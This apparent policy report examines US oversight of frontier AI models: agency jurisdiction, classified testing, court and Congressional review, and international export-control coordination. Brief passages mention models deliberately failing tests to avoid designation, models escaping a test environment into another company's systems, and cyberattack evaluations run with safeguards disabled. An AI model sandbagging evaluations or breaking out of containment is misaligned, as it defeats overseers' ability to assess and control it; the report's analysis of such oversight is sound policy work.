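A bipartisan bill from July would let the Department of Homeland Security, rather than Commerce, order a company to shut down a model in some emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were also working on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models but would override state laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

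The three Commerce proposals would give a civil agency the power to block a frontier model for the first time, so they would not strictly be a return to civil oversight. How civil the new regulator would be is also debatable, because BIS is part of the Commerce Department too, and CAISI already works mostly on national security.

The encryption cases suggest that it matters who can overrule the regulator. Congress assigned standards to a civil agency in 1987, but the NSA could soon delay them. When Commerce took over encryption export licences in 1996, the Justice Department gained a vote on disputed ones. If a bill put the AI regulator in Commerce but let the Pentagon or the NSA veto its decisions, it would add a layer of national security control over a nominally civil regulator. If it left BIS free to send another letter like the one in June, developers would have two regulators within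 Commerce.

### Two cases that health agencies kept

These predictions come from about a dozen cases chosen because a security agency became involved, so they can show what such agencies do once involved, but not how often they get involved. The cases are also not independent, because the same few agencies and statutes recur and most of the recent ones involve fear of China. DNA synthesis and medical devices are a useful test because both raised security fears, yet health agencies kept a leading role.

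Companies that make DNA to order could unknowingly supply someone building a dangerous virus. In 2010 the Department of Health and Human Services asked them to check orders for sequences from dangerous pathogens, verify their customers and report suspicious requests to the FBI. Compliance was voluntary. In 2024 the White House science office announced that researchers with federal funding would have to buy from companies that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered that policy replaced within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a replacement.

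The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical devices, some of which hackers could use to harm patients. It issued guidance on device cybersecurity in 2014, and in 2017 it approved a software fix for about 465,000 pacemakers that a nearby attacker could have reprogrammed. In December 2022 Congress let the agency refuse new internet-connected devices whose makers had no plan to address security flaws.

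In both cases officials started with guidance and their existing powers, and a funding condition or a statute came more than eight years later. So government agencies in general probably use existing powers first. This pattern doesn't help predict whether a security agency will take the lead.

A foreign connection doesn't settle that question either. In January 2025 the FDA and the Homeland Security agency CISA warned that a Chinese-made patient monitor, the Contec CMS8000, sent patient data to an address written into its software. Some security researchers later thought careless design was more likely than sabotage, but the evidence was still more specific than any that American agencies have published against DJI. CISA analysed the software, while the FDA told hospitals that relied on the monitor's remote features to unplug it.

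The FDA may have kept the lead because it could already refuse a device before sale and had staff who understood the harm to patients. CAISI has testers but no power to refuse a model. The bills would add that power, but it may not be enough to keep a civil agency in charge. The FCC could already refuse drones but still had to ban new foreign-made drone models because of a finding by security officials.

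## Secrecy, and review by courts and Congress

Any agency that tests frontier AI, whether a civil regulator or a security agency, will have to keep some information secret. The Congressional Research Service notes that when OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let the Commerce Department's institute test their models, the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the results. Executive Order 14409 went further by classifying the test itself, and officials have not published the framework for using the test.

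Officials can hide a model's capabilities, how they tested it, the rule they apply to the results, or their decision about a particular model. A reason that justifies hiding one of these may not justify hiding another.

### Four things to keep secret

If testers found that an unreleased model could break into widely used hospital software, announcing this would tell attackers where to look before the software's maker had repaired the flaw. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the government might also want to stay vague about frontier capabilities for a while to give policymakers time to respond.

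Both arguments support delaying publication. They weaken once the maker has issued a fix or rival models can do the same, and they hardly apply to an open-weight model, which any government can download and test. CAISI had published security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models so that American businesses could avoid them. Senator Ted Budd cited this example in a letter asking the White House to let the centre publish again, which his office released as *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). CSET also warns that too much secrecy could make other countries mistrust or misread the United States.

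The reasons for keeping test questions secret last longer. Merve Hickok, who runs a non-profit centre on AI policy, criticises the order but accepts in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026) that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. Developers could also train a model on published questions, or teach it to fail them if they wanted to avoid a designation. But an agency could keep the questions secret and still publish the kinds of task it sets, how many attempts a model gets, and how often two teams of testers reach the same score.

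Hiding the rule is much harder to justify, because a company cannot follow a rule it has not read or show that officials broke it. Officials might fear that developers would build models just below a published threshold. Buyers of fast computers did something similar by linking machines that were each under the export limit, but the government published those limits anyway.

Decisions about a single model can involve trade secrets, since testers may ask about its architecture and training data. If word got out that officials had held a model back, spies would also know which one was worth stealing. Most of these reasons for secrecy no longer apply once the developer releases or abandons the model. An AI regulator could then publish its decision, as the FTC publishes its complaints and settlements. If it never publishes its decisions, outsiders can't tell whether it treats similar models from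 different companies alike.

### How security decisions escape the usual rules

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 normally requires a federal agency to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments, and it lets courts cancel decisions that are arbitrary or unlawful. The U.S. Code's section on *Rule making* exempts matters that involve "a military or foreign affairs function of the United States" from the comment process. In 1973 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, called the breadth of this exemption unwarranted. Congress left it in place. *The Lost History of the APA’s Foreign Affairs Exception*, a law review article, describes growing confusion about what counts as foreign affairs. The exemption does not prevent court challenges to the finished rule.

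Most of BIS's work has a wider exemption, which also covers ordinary court review, under a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024). The 1979 export law had the same exemption, and the National Academies found that the 1979 law was the only major export statute to shield the Commerce Department from review in this way. But in the older text, the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review*, Congress also said it wanted officials to propose export rules for public comment where practicable. The 2018 section does not mention public comment. Companies can still bring constitutional claims and the narrower kind of claim that Changji Esquel tried.

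When a case does reach court, the government can often show classified evidence to the judge alone and rely on it to win. The other side never sees the evidence, so the judge has to find any mistakes without help from the people who know the facts best. Sometimes the judge does not examine the evidence, which is partly why DJI's case went back to the lower court in August 2026.

The state secrets privilege removes evidence from a case, so neither side can use it. Judges sometimes dismiss a lawsuit that cannot continue without it. The Supreme Court set out the modern rules in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), a lawsuit by the widows of three civilian engineers who died when an Air Force bomber testing secret equipment crashed. The widows asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused, and the Court upheld the refusal without reading the report. Almost 50 years later, one engineer's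 daughter found a declassified copy, which described maintenance failures and revealed little about the secret equipment.

### What companies have won and lost

In 2012 Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, bought several planned wind farms in Oregon near a Navy training range. CFIUS objected, and President Obama ordered Ralls to sell them. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit declined to consider whether the purchase threatened national security. But it ruled that the government had taken Ralls's property without due process, because it had not shown Ralls the unclassified evidence or given the company a chance to respond. Ralls had no right to see the classified evidence.

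The ruling depended on Ralls's existing ownership of the wind farms under state law. The court contrasted this with an earlier case about rights that depended on a government licence that officials could revoke at any time. An AI developer owns its models and has contracts with its customers, so it could make an argument like Ralls's. Its claim would be weaker if it had lost only an export licence.

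Xiaomi, the Chinese phone maker, successfully challenged the substance of a Pentagon decision. In January 2021 the Pentagon listed it as a "Communist Chinese military company", which would have barred Americans from owning its shares. The Pentagon gave no reasons until Xiaomi sued, and then produced a two-page memorandum that misquoted the statute. The two facts it relied on were that Xiaomi's chief executive had received an award as an "Outstanding Builder of Socialism with Chinese Characteristics" and that the company planned to invest in 5G and AI.

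Judge Rudolph Contreras of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked the listing that March in *Xiaomi Corporation v. Department of Defense* (2021). He found that the Pentagon had not explained how the two facts met the legal test, and that they did not show Xiaomi was "affiliated" with the Chinese military. In May he also blocked the listing of Luokung, a mapping software company, in *Luokung Technology Corp. v. Dept. of Defense* (2021), again because the evidence was thin and the Pentagon had read "affiliated" too broadly. Luokung's law firm, Dorsey & Whitney (2021), said the Pentagon had misspelled the company's name.

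Congress later widened the definition, and since December 2024 the Pentagon's list has covered companies in "close formal or informal association" with the Chinese military and certain other bodies. Even under the wider definition, the listing of WuXi AppTec, which does research and manufacturing for drug companies, failed in court. The Pentagon published one sentence of reasons for the listing, and WuXi first saw the internal report supporting it during the lawsuit.

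According to the report, a Chinese state aviation company owned 5.32% of WuXi, but according to the report's sources, WuXi shares made up 5.32% of a fund run by the aviation company. WuXi calculated the fund's holding at about $200,000, or roughly 0.001% of WuXi. The report also treated WuXi as a research partner of Chinese universities with defence links, because a government table named it as an outside laboratory in drug studies at their hospitals. The same table listed the University of Michigan in a more central role. Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked the listing in August 2026, in *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense*. If the report had been classified, WuXi could not have pointed out these errors.

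TikTok lost its court case because it was challenging Congress's judgement about a threat. A 2024 law required its Chinese parent, ByteDance, to sell the app's American business or lose access to American app stores and hosting. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law. It assumed the First Amendment applied, but used a moderately strict test because the law was aimed at Chinese control of the app rather than at particular views. The law passed that test because of the fear that China could obtain data on 170 million American users. The Court gave weight to the government's prediction even though China might never ask for the data. The Court said it relied only on the public record, and Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately to welcome its refusal to consider secret evidence.

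Companies have done best when they could show that officials misread evidence, ignored a legal test, withheld unclassified evidence or, as Judge Lin found in Anthropic's case, punished criticism. They have usually lost when they asked a judge to decide how dangerous something was, as Philip Karn did over his encryption diskette.

A company's chances in court also depend on which statute the government uses. Xiaomi, Luokung and WuXi all won under the Administrative Procedure Act, which does not apply to most BIS decisions. If BIS based an is-informed letter on a memorandum as poor as the one about Xiaomi, the recipient could not simply ask a court to cancel it as arbitrary. This gives officials a reason to prefer export controls when their evidence is weak.

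### Opening up the classified benchmark

A developer that disagreed with the NSA director's designation of its model would have little basis for a lawsuit. Courts normally review only decisions with legal consequences, and a designation imposes no duties. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, according to its final section as printed in the Federal Register. Making the tests voluntary protects developers from a licensing system but also makes the tests hard to challenge in court, so any check on them will probably have to come from inside the government or from Congress.

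The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. This slightly overstates the director's role, because the Treasury and CISA help design the benchmark, but the director makes the final determination.

The federation proposes two remedies. First, the Pentagon would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they do not depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. Second, NIST would publish criteria, based on what each organisation does, for choosing the trusted partners that get early access to a model.

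The second proposal would be easy to adopt, because describing which hospitals or power companies qualify need not reveal anything about the test. The first would take more time and money, and its assessors would be more independent of developers than of the government. The Pentagon sponsors the centres the federation names, and some already work for the agencies they would be checking. The centres would probably catch technical errors, but they might be slower to say that the NSA wanted a model for itself.

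Two weeks after the order, the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, published *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), which asks who will run the tests, who will have the final say on releasing a model, and who else might influence the decision. The center also doubted that CISA could do its share after losing a third of its staff. Commerce was managing the reviews by October, which partly answers the first question. The order leaves the final say on release to developers, but Axios has since reported that officials rejected some models.

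Secrecy makes the third question especially hard to answer. The institute cites reports that the investor David Sacks, who had already left his White House post, helped delay the order and dropped his opposition when the review period shrank from 90 days to 30. Officials could publish a list of the people who lobby them about a model without revealing any test questions.

Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House lawyer, describes a related problem in her 2025 book *The Double Black Box*. Even the engineers who build an AI system often cannot explain why it gave a particular answer. When a security agency uses the system in secret, overseers must get past the agency's secrecy before they can examine the system's reasoning. Deeks is mainly concerned with the government's own use of AI, such as choosing military targets. Her argument applies less directly to tests of commercial models,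 because the developers can study those models too, but it applies fully once the NSA uses the models in its own work or lets an AI system grade the tests.

A second group with security clearances could repeat a sample of the classified tests and report whether it got the same results. Defenders of classification can argue that published tests would guide attackers and help developers cheat, but that does not explain why no independent team should see the questions. Agencies could also publish old questions once software makers had fixed the flaws involved. DES and Dual_EC_DRBG showed that publishing alone is not enough, and that somebody independent also has to see the part that stays secret.

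### What Congress could see

| Overseer | What it could see of AI testing | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| House and Senate intelligence committees | The NSA's benchmark and its own use of the models | Members cannot tell the public what they learn |
| House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees | Proposed changes to export rules, before they take effect | The duty to notify them does not mention private letters to companies |
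| House Science and Senate Commerce committees | CAISI's budget, staff and unclassified tests | Classified results may go to other committees |
| Inspectors general | Files and staff inside their own agency | Each sees only part of a system run by several agencies |
| GAO | The work of several agencies, if Congress requests an audit | Intelligence agencies have often resisted its audits |

By law, intelligence agencies must keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of their activities. The NSA could argue that testing a commercial product is not an intelligence activity, but the committees control enough of its budget to insist on a briefing. Even a briefing may not change much. For years the committees knew that the NSA was collecting records of most Americans' telephone calls, but members who objected could not tell voters why. After Edward Snowden disclosed the programme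 in 2013, a federal privacy board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which it had made a concrete difference to a counter-terrorism investigation. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the law had never authorised the programme.

The Export Control Reform Act requires the president to notify two congressional committees before changing the export regulations and to explain why. A letter to one company does not change the regulations, so Lutnick could probably cut off Fable 5 without telling either committee first. Congress can still demand records afterwards, as it did over chip licences for China.

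Inspectors general can read classified files and interview staff, so they are well placed to check whether testers followed their own procedures. Their independence is less secure than it was. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Pentagon's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them.

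Hickok points out that Executive Order 14409 does not require even an unclassified summary for Congress and gives GAO no role. GAO's powers come from statute, so it does not need the president's permission to conduct a review, but someone in Congress has to request one. Publishing a yearly count of the models tested, designated and delayed would be a modest start. The government already publishes yearly figures on its foreign intelligence surveillance, and similar figures on AI would not help anyone attack a computer.

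### Evidence that secrecy went too far

Later disclosures could show whether officials hid too much. If Commerce's undisclosed evidence about Fable 5 contains only the demonstration that Anthropic reproduced with eight other models, officials had little to protect. Secrecy would also look excessive if a finding stayed classified long after software makers had fixed the flaw or a foreign laboratory had published the same result. If a secret assessment proved to have mistakes like those in the WuXi report, that would show that secrecy had shielded officials from correction.

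The pattern of decisions could be more damaging than any single document. Officials might turn out to have delayed models from companies they were quarrelling with while approving equally capable ones from others. They might also turn out to have released findings that supported their policies, such as weaknesses in Chinese models, and withheld comparable findings about American ones.

Other evidence would favour the officials. If attackers quickly used a method from a leaked test, or developers' scores changed sharply after they saw the questions, critics would have to accept that classifying the test had been useful.

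Such comparisons would require agencies to record why they classified each finding and when they would reconsider. The government's 2009 order on classified information already requires a declassification date, but if officials cannot settle on an earlier one, they usually set it ten years out, long after a frontier model has become outdated.

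## International coordination

When only one country controls an export, the control mostly helps that country's foreign competitors, as American satellite makers found after 1998. Western governments have therefore tried since the start of the Cold War to agree on what to control. The groups they set up differ mainly in their membership and in whether one member can block another's sale.

### CoCom and the power to block an ally's sale

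From 1950 to 1994 the United States and its allies used CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to keep common lists of goods to withhold from communist countries. Its members were most of the NATO countries, joined later by Japan and Australia. Arms and nuclear materials caused little debate, but members argued constantly about civilian goods with military uses, such as computers and jet engines.

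CoCom's members let one another veto their exports, according to the US House Select Committee's *U.S. Export Policy Toward the PRC*. If a French company wanted to sell a computer on CoCom's control list to Poland, France would take the request to the weekly meeting in Paris, and the sale could go ahead only if every other member agreed.

No treaty obliged CoCom's members to cooperate. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a chapter of a 1979 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, attributes their early cooperation mainly to American aid. In 1949 American aid to Western Europe was almost $6.3 billion, more than three times the region's trade with Eastern Europe. A 1951 law threatened to end aid to countries that sold embargoed goods, though no president carried out the threat. By 1955 trade with Eastern Europe was worth more than the aid, but members stayed because they still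 found CoCom useful. Secrecy may have helped too, since without it critics at home might have forced some governments to withdraw.

The United States was known as CoCom's strictest member, but by the 1970s it was also requesting about half of the exceptions, partly because American companies led the world in computers. In 1978, CoCom approved 1,035 exceptions, 500 of them American. Members used the veto more to inspect one another's sales than to block them.

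CoCom could not punish violators. In the early 1980s, Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg secretly sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. Japan prosecuted Toshiba Machine, and the US Congress barred the company's products from the American market for three years. The United States also demanded a say when allies re-exported American goods to one another. European officials told a National Academies delegation around 1990 that they saw this as a threat to their sovereignty.

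### Wassenaar and the Russian veto

The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom in 1996. It has no official target country, and Russia was among its founders. Any of its 42 members can block a change to the common control lists, but each decides alone whether to license an export. Italy could therefore give Hacking Team a general licence to export spyware, even though it had agreed to control such software.

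Since invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia has vetoed most significant additions to the Wassenaar Arrangement's control lists. The changes in the arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) concern items such as lasers, cameras and parachutes. Russia has also kept out Montenegro, which had met the conditions for joining, according to a Montenegrin government document quoted in The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025). The arrangement has no procedure for expelling members, and Russia could veto its own removal, according to CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*.

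Like-minded members have instead adopted the blocked controls on their own. In September 2024 BIS introduced a licence exception for 24 technologies in fields such as quantum computing and chipmaking. An American company can ship one of these items without an individual licence to a country that has an equivalent control on it. This gives allies a commercial reason to copy the American controls, and Russia cannot stop them. By late 2024, eleven countries had adopted or announced matching controls.

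But national lists can leave gaps. The law firm Hogan Lovells counts seven EU countries with their own lists, which may differ in wording and coverage. Goods move freely inside the EU, so an exporter could send a controlled machine from France to a member state without the control and export it from there. In 2025 all 27 member states accepted the extra controls, and the Commission added them to the common EU list. The memorandum to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) attributes the small number of changes agreed internationally to Russia's behaviour. The EU list took effect on 15 November, and Britain scheduled similar entries for 16 December, according to EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025).

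Governments still value the older export control bodies. *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a chapter from the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, found no significant attempt to dismantle them in 2025. Taiwan, Singapore and Israel follow the Wassenaar Arrangement's control lists without being members. CSIS says European governments are wary of a new group that would openly target China.

Adding frontier AI models to the Wassenaar list would require Russia's consent, so a smaller group of countries is the more likely route. But allies need to see the text of a control to match it. BIS abandoned its published rule on model weights in May 2025, and the June 2026 letter to Anthropic was private, so other governments had no text to copy from it.

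### Large drones and the missile regime

The Missile Technology Control Regime began in 1987 as an informal understanding among the G7 countries and now has 35 members, including Russia. Members agreed to a strong presumption against exporting any missile or drone that can carry at least 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. The MQ-9 Reaper, a large American armed drone, easily exceeds both limits. China, which is not a member, sold armed drones to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and others while American companies waited for permission to export theirs.

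The first Trump administration tried to persuade the other members to relax the rule for slower drones. When that failed, it announced in July 2020 that the United States would treat drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres an hour as less sensitive items. This included the Reaper, which flies at under 500. In September 2025 the State Department went further and said it would review sales of large drones as it reviews those of crewed military aircraft.

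Officials reasonably argued that a rule written for missiles suited reusable aircraft badly, and that Chinese sales had made American restraint less useful. But members need consensus only to change the regime's text, not to change how they apply it, so Russia or any other member can now reinterpret an inconvenient rule just as easily.

| Group | Members | What needs unanimity | Who decides on a sale |
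|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom, 1950–1994 | The United States and its allies | Lists and exceptions | All members |
| Missile regime, from 1987 | 35 states, including Russia | Guidelines and list | Exporting state |
| Wassenaar, from 1996 | 42 states, including Russia | Lists | Exporting state |
| Matching controls, from 2024 | The United States and states with equivalent rules | Nothing | Exporting state |

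### GPS and Galileo

GPS, the US military's satellite navigation system, tests how far allies trust a service that one of them can withdraw. In the 1990s the Pentagon deliberately added errors to the civilian signal, so an ordinary receiver could be wrong by about 100 metres. President Clinton ended this practice in May 2000, but Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the United States could still deny the service in a crisis. They argue that this possibility was enough to make Europe fund Galileo, Russia revive its GLONASS system and China build BeiDou. They see frontier AI as a close parallel.

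The dates are consistent with this account but don't prove it. The European Commission proposed Galileo in 1999, and transport ministers released the main development money in March 2002, nearly two years after the American signal had improved. Fear of losing GPS would explain why they went ahead, but so would the aerospace jobs and the share of a growing market that the Commission had promised.

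Private companies were supposed to pay most of the cost of deploying Galileo and earn it back from customers. That plan collapsed in 2007, largely because GPS was free, and EU governments then paid for the whole system. The hope of profit cannot explain that decision, although the governments also fought hard to win contracts for their own companies. Galileo's encrypted signal for governments is better evidence of a security motive, since few commercial customers needed one. Yet in 2004 the EU agreed to arrange Galileo's signals so that American forces could jam them in a war zone without jamming their own military signal. Galileo therefore gives Europe a backup if it loses GPS, but little protection against American jamming.

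Fear of being denied access to GPS was probably the main reason Galileo survived after 2007. Industrial policy seems at least as important in explaining how it began, which Woodward and Rogoyski leave out. Europe has also restricted access itself. After Britain voted to leave the EU, Brussels excluded British companies from sensitive work on the encrypted signal they had helped to develop. Britain planned its own satellite system, then abandoned it in 2020.

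### Reactions to the Fable shutdown

Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days before the G7 leaders met at Evian, France. At the summit, President Emmanuel Macron warned that nobody would buy American AI if it might be shut off at any moment (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). He welcomed American recognition that frontier models could be dangerous, but called the directive a "strictly nationalist" reaction (Newsday, 2026). The leaders discussed giving "trusted partners", either countries or companies, access to the best American models for cyber defence. Sources quoted by The National (2026) presented the idea as a way to stop China catching up.

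Europe already had plans to depend less on American technology before the shutdown. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) describes a package that the European Commission had released on 3 June, with a target of €422 billion in investment over ten years. The shutdown gave politicians who already wanted to support European AI companies a much better argument, and many pointed to Mistral, the French developer. As with Galileo, it is hard to separate their fear of losing access from their hopes for local industry.

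Copying frontier AI would be much harder than copying GPS. A navigation system stays useful for decades, but the cost of a leading AI training run has grown by a factor of 2.4 to 3.5 each year, according to estimates cited by Woodward and Rogoyski. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI. About 70% of the national AI projects in one index have a foreign partner, usually an American one. The EU plans four or five centres with about 100,000 processors each, while one of Elon Musk's American data centres already has about 550,000.

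They therefore advise most countries not to try to train frontier models. A government could run open-weight models on its own computers for sensitive work, at a cost of tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, and negotiate standing guarantees of access to the best American models. It should store the weights itself, because a foreign government can also close a download site. It would also need enough computing power to run them. The Chinese developer Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors for its open-weight model Kimi K3.

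Woodward and Rogoyski also warn that unexplained restrictions push users towards rival suppliers, and the best open-weight models come from China. Relying on those models is also risky, because Beijing could stop its companies from releasing future ones, and in July Washington was reportedly considering limits on Chinese models.

Macron's prediction about buyers is hard to test because the controls lasted only 18 days and customers had few equally capable alternatives. A longer cut-off, or a smaller gap between American and Chinese models, would make his prediction much more plausible.

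### What governments already do together on AI

Nine countries and the EU launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety" as Britain and the United States had already done with their own institutes. Members compare testing methods and run joint exercises, but the network has no authority over developers. Belfield had hoped that it would grow into an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and that a separate agreement would let only countries that met the new agency's standards import the most advanced chips.

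The most useful public result of cooperation between institutes is the joint assessment of Kimi K3 by the British AI Security Institute and CAISI, published on 23 July 2026, a week after the model's launch and shortly before the scheduled release of its weights. In one test, models tried to exploit 41 recent flaws in a web browser's engine. Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, whereas the best closed models did so about 20 times. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting a simulated network attack, which it completed once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models.

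The comparison has limits because the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, which customers cannot do. Still, governments knew roughly what attackers might gain before anyone could download the model. The assessment appeared on the British institute's website a month after the Trump administration told CAISI to stop publishing. Working with a more open partner may be one way to publish American findings, though this assessment concerned a Chinese model.

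The EU has given the strongest legal powers to a civil body, the European Commission. Its AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, pose a systemic risk. Their developers must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

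The EU's AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The act therefore doesn't apply when a European intelligence service uses a model for those purposes, but it does apply when a company sells the same model to the public. The act also generally excludes research and testing before release, although models can cause harm at that stage. OpenAI disclosed in July that models under evaluation had broken out of a test environment and into another company's systems. The Commission can keep an American model off the European market, but it cannot require the US government to allow a model to be supplied there.

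### Do security agencies make agreement easier?

Allied intelligence agencies already have secure networks, cleared staff and decades of practice in sharing secrets. Some findings, such as an unpatched flaw in software that hospitals use, are much safer to share through these agencies than through a large international body. Macron proposed at Evian that the relevant agencies cooperate first on security and cybersecurity.

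Security agencies also know how to check whether a rival is keeping a promise. From 1972, American and Soviet spy satellites made it possible to verify limits on nuclear missiles. Belfield describes a possible equivalent for AI, in which an auditor sends coded queries to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that fails to respond in time may be running an undeclared training run, but the auditor learns nothing about the chip's work. He thinks AI may be easier to monitor than nuclear technology in one respect, because many of the steps in making advanced chips can each be performed by only one to three companies in the world.

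The skills used for verification are also useful for espionage. In 1999 it emerged that American intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military, which helped destroy the inspection system. China would have similar grounds to refuse an inspector with links to the NSA, and American companies would be unlikely to welcome one from China's security ministry. Both sides would more easily accept a technical body with staff from several countries, even if intelligence agencies helped design its tools.

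Classification also makes coordination between allies harder. Allies cannot compare their own tests with the NSA's benchmark unless the agency shares it, which it will probably do with only a few. An article from CEPA, a Washington think tank, argued that if intelligence evidence supported the controls on Fable and Mythos, officials should have released some of it. In the EU, national security remains the responsibility of member states, so the NSA's natural partners are agencies in Paris or Berlin, but the officials who can take a model off the European market work for the Commission in Brussels.

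Security agencies are most likely to help a few close allies share tests and warnings quickly. They are less suited to writing rules that dozens of countries will accept, or to persuading rivals that an inspection is honest.

Talks between the United States and China have had modest results. Diplomats and security officials from the two countries first met formally on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement did not require either country to allow inspections, which probably made it easier to agree on but leaves each with no way to check that the other is complying.
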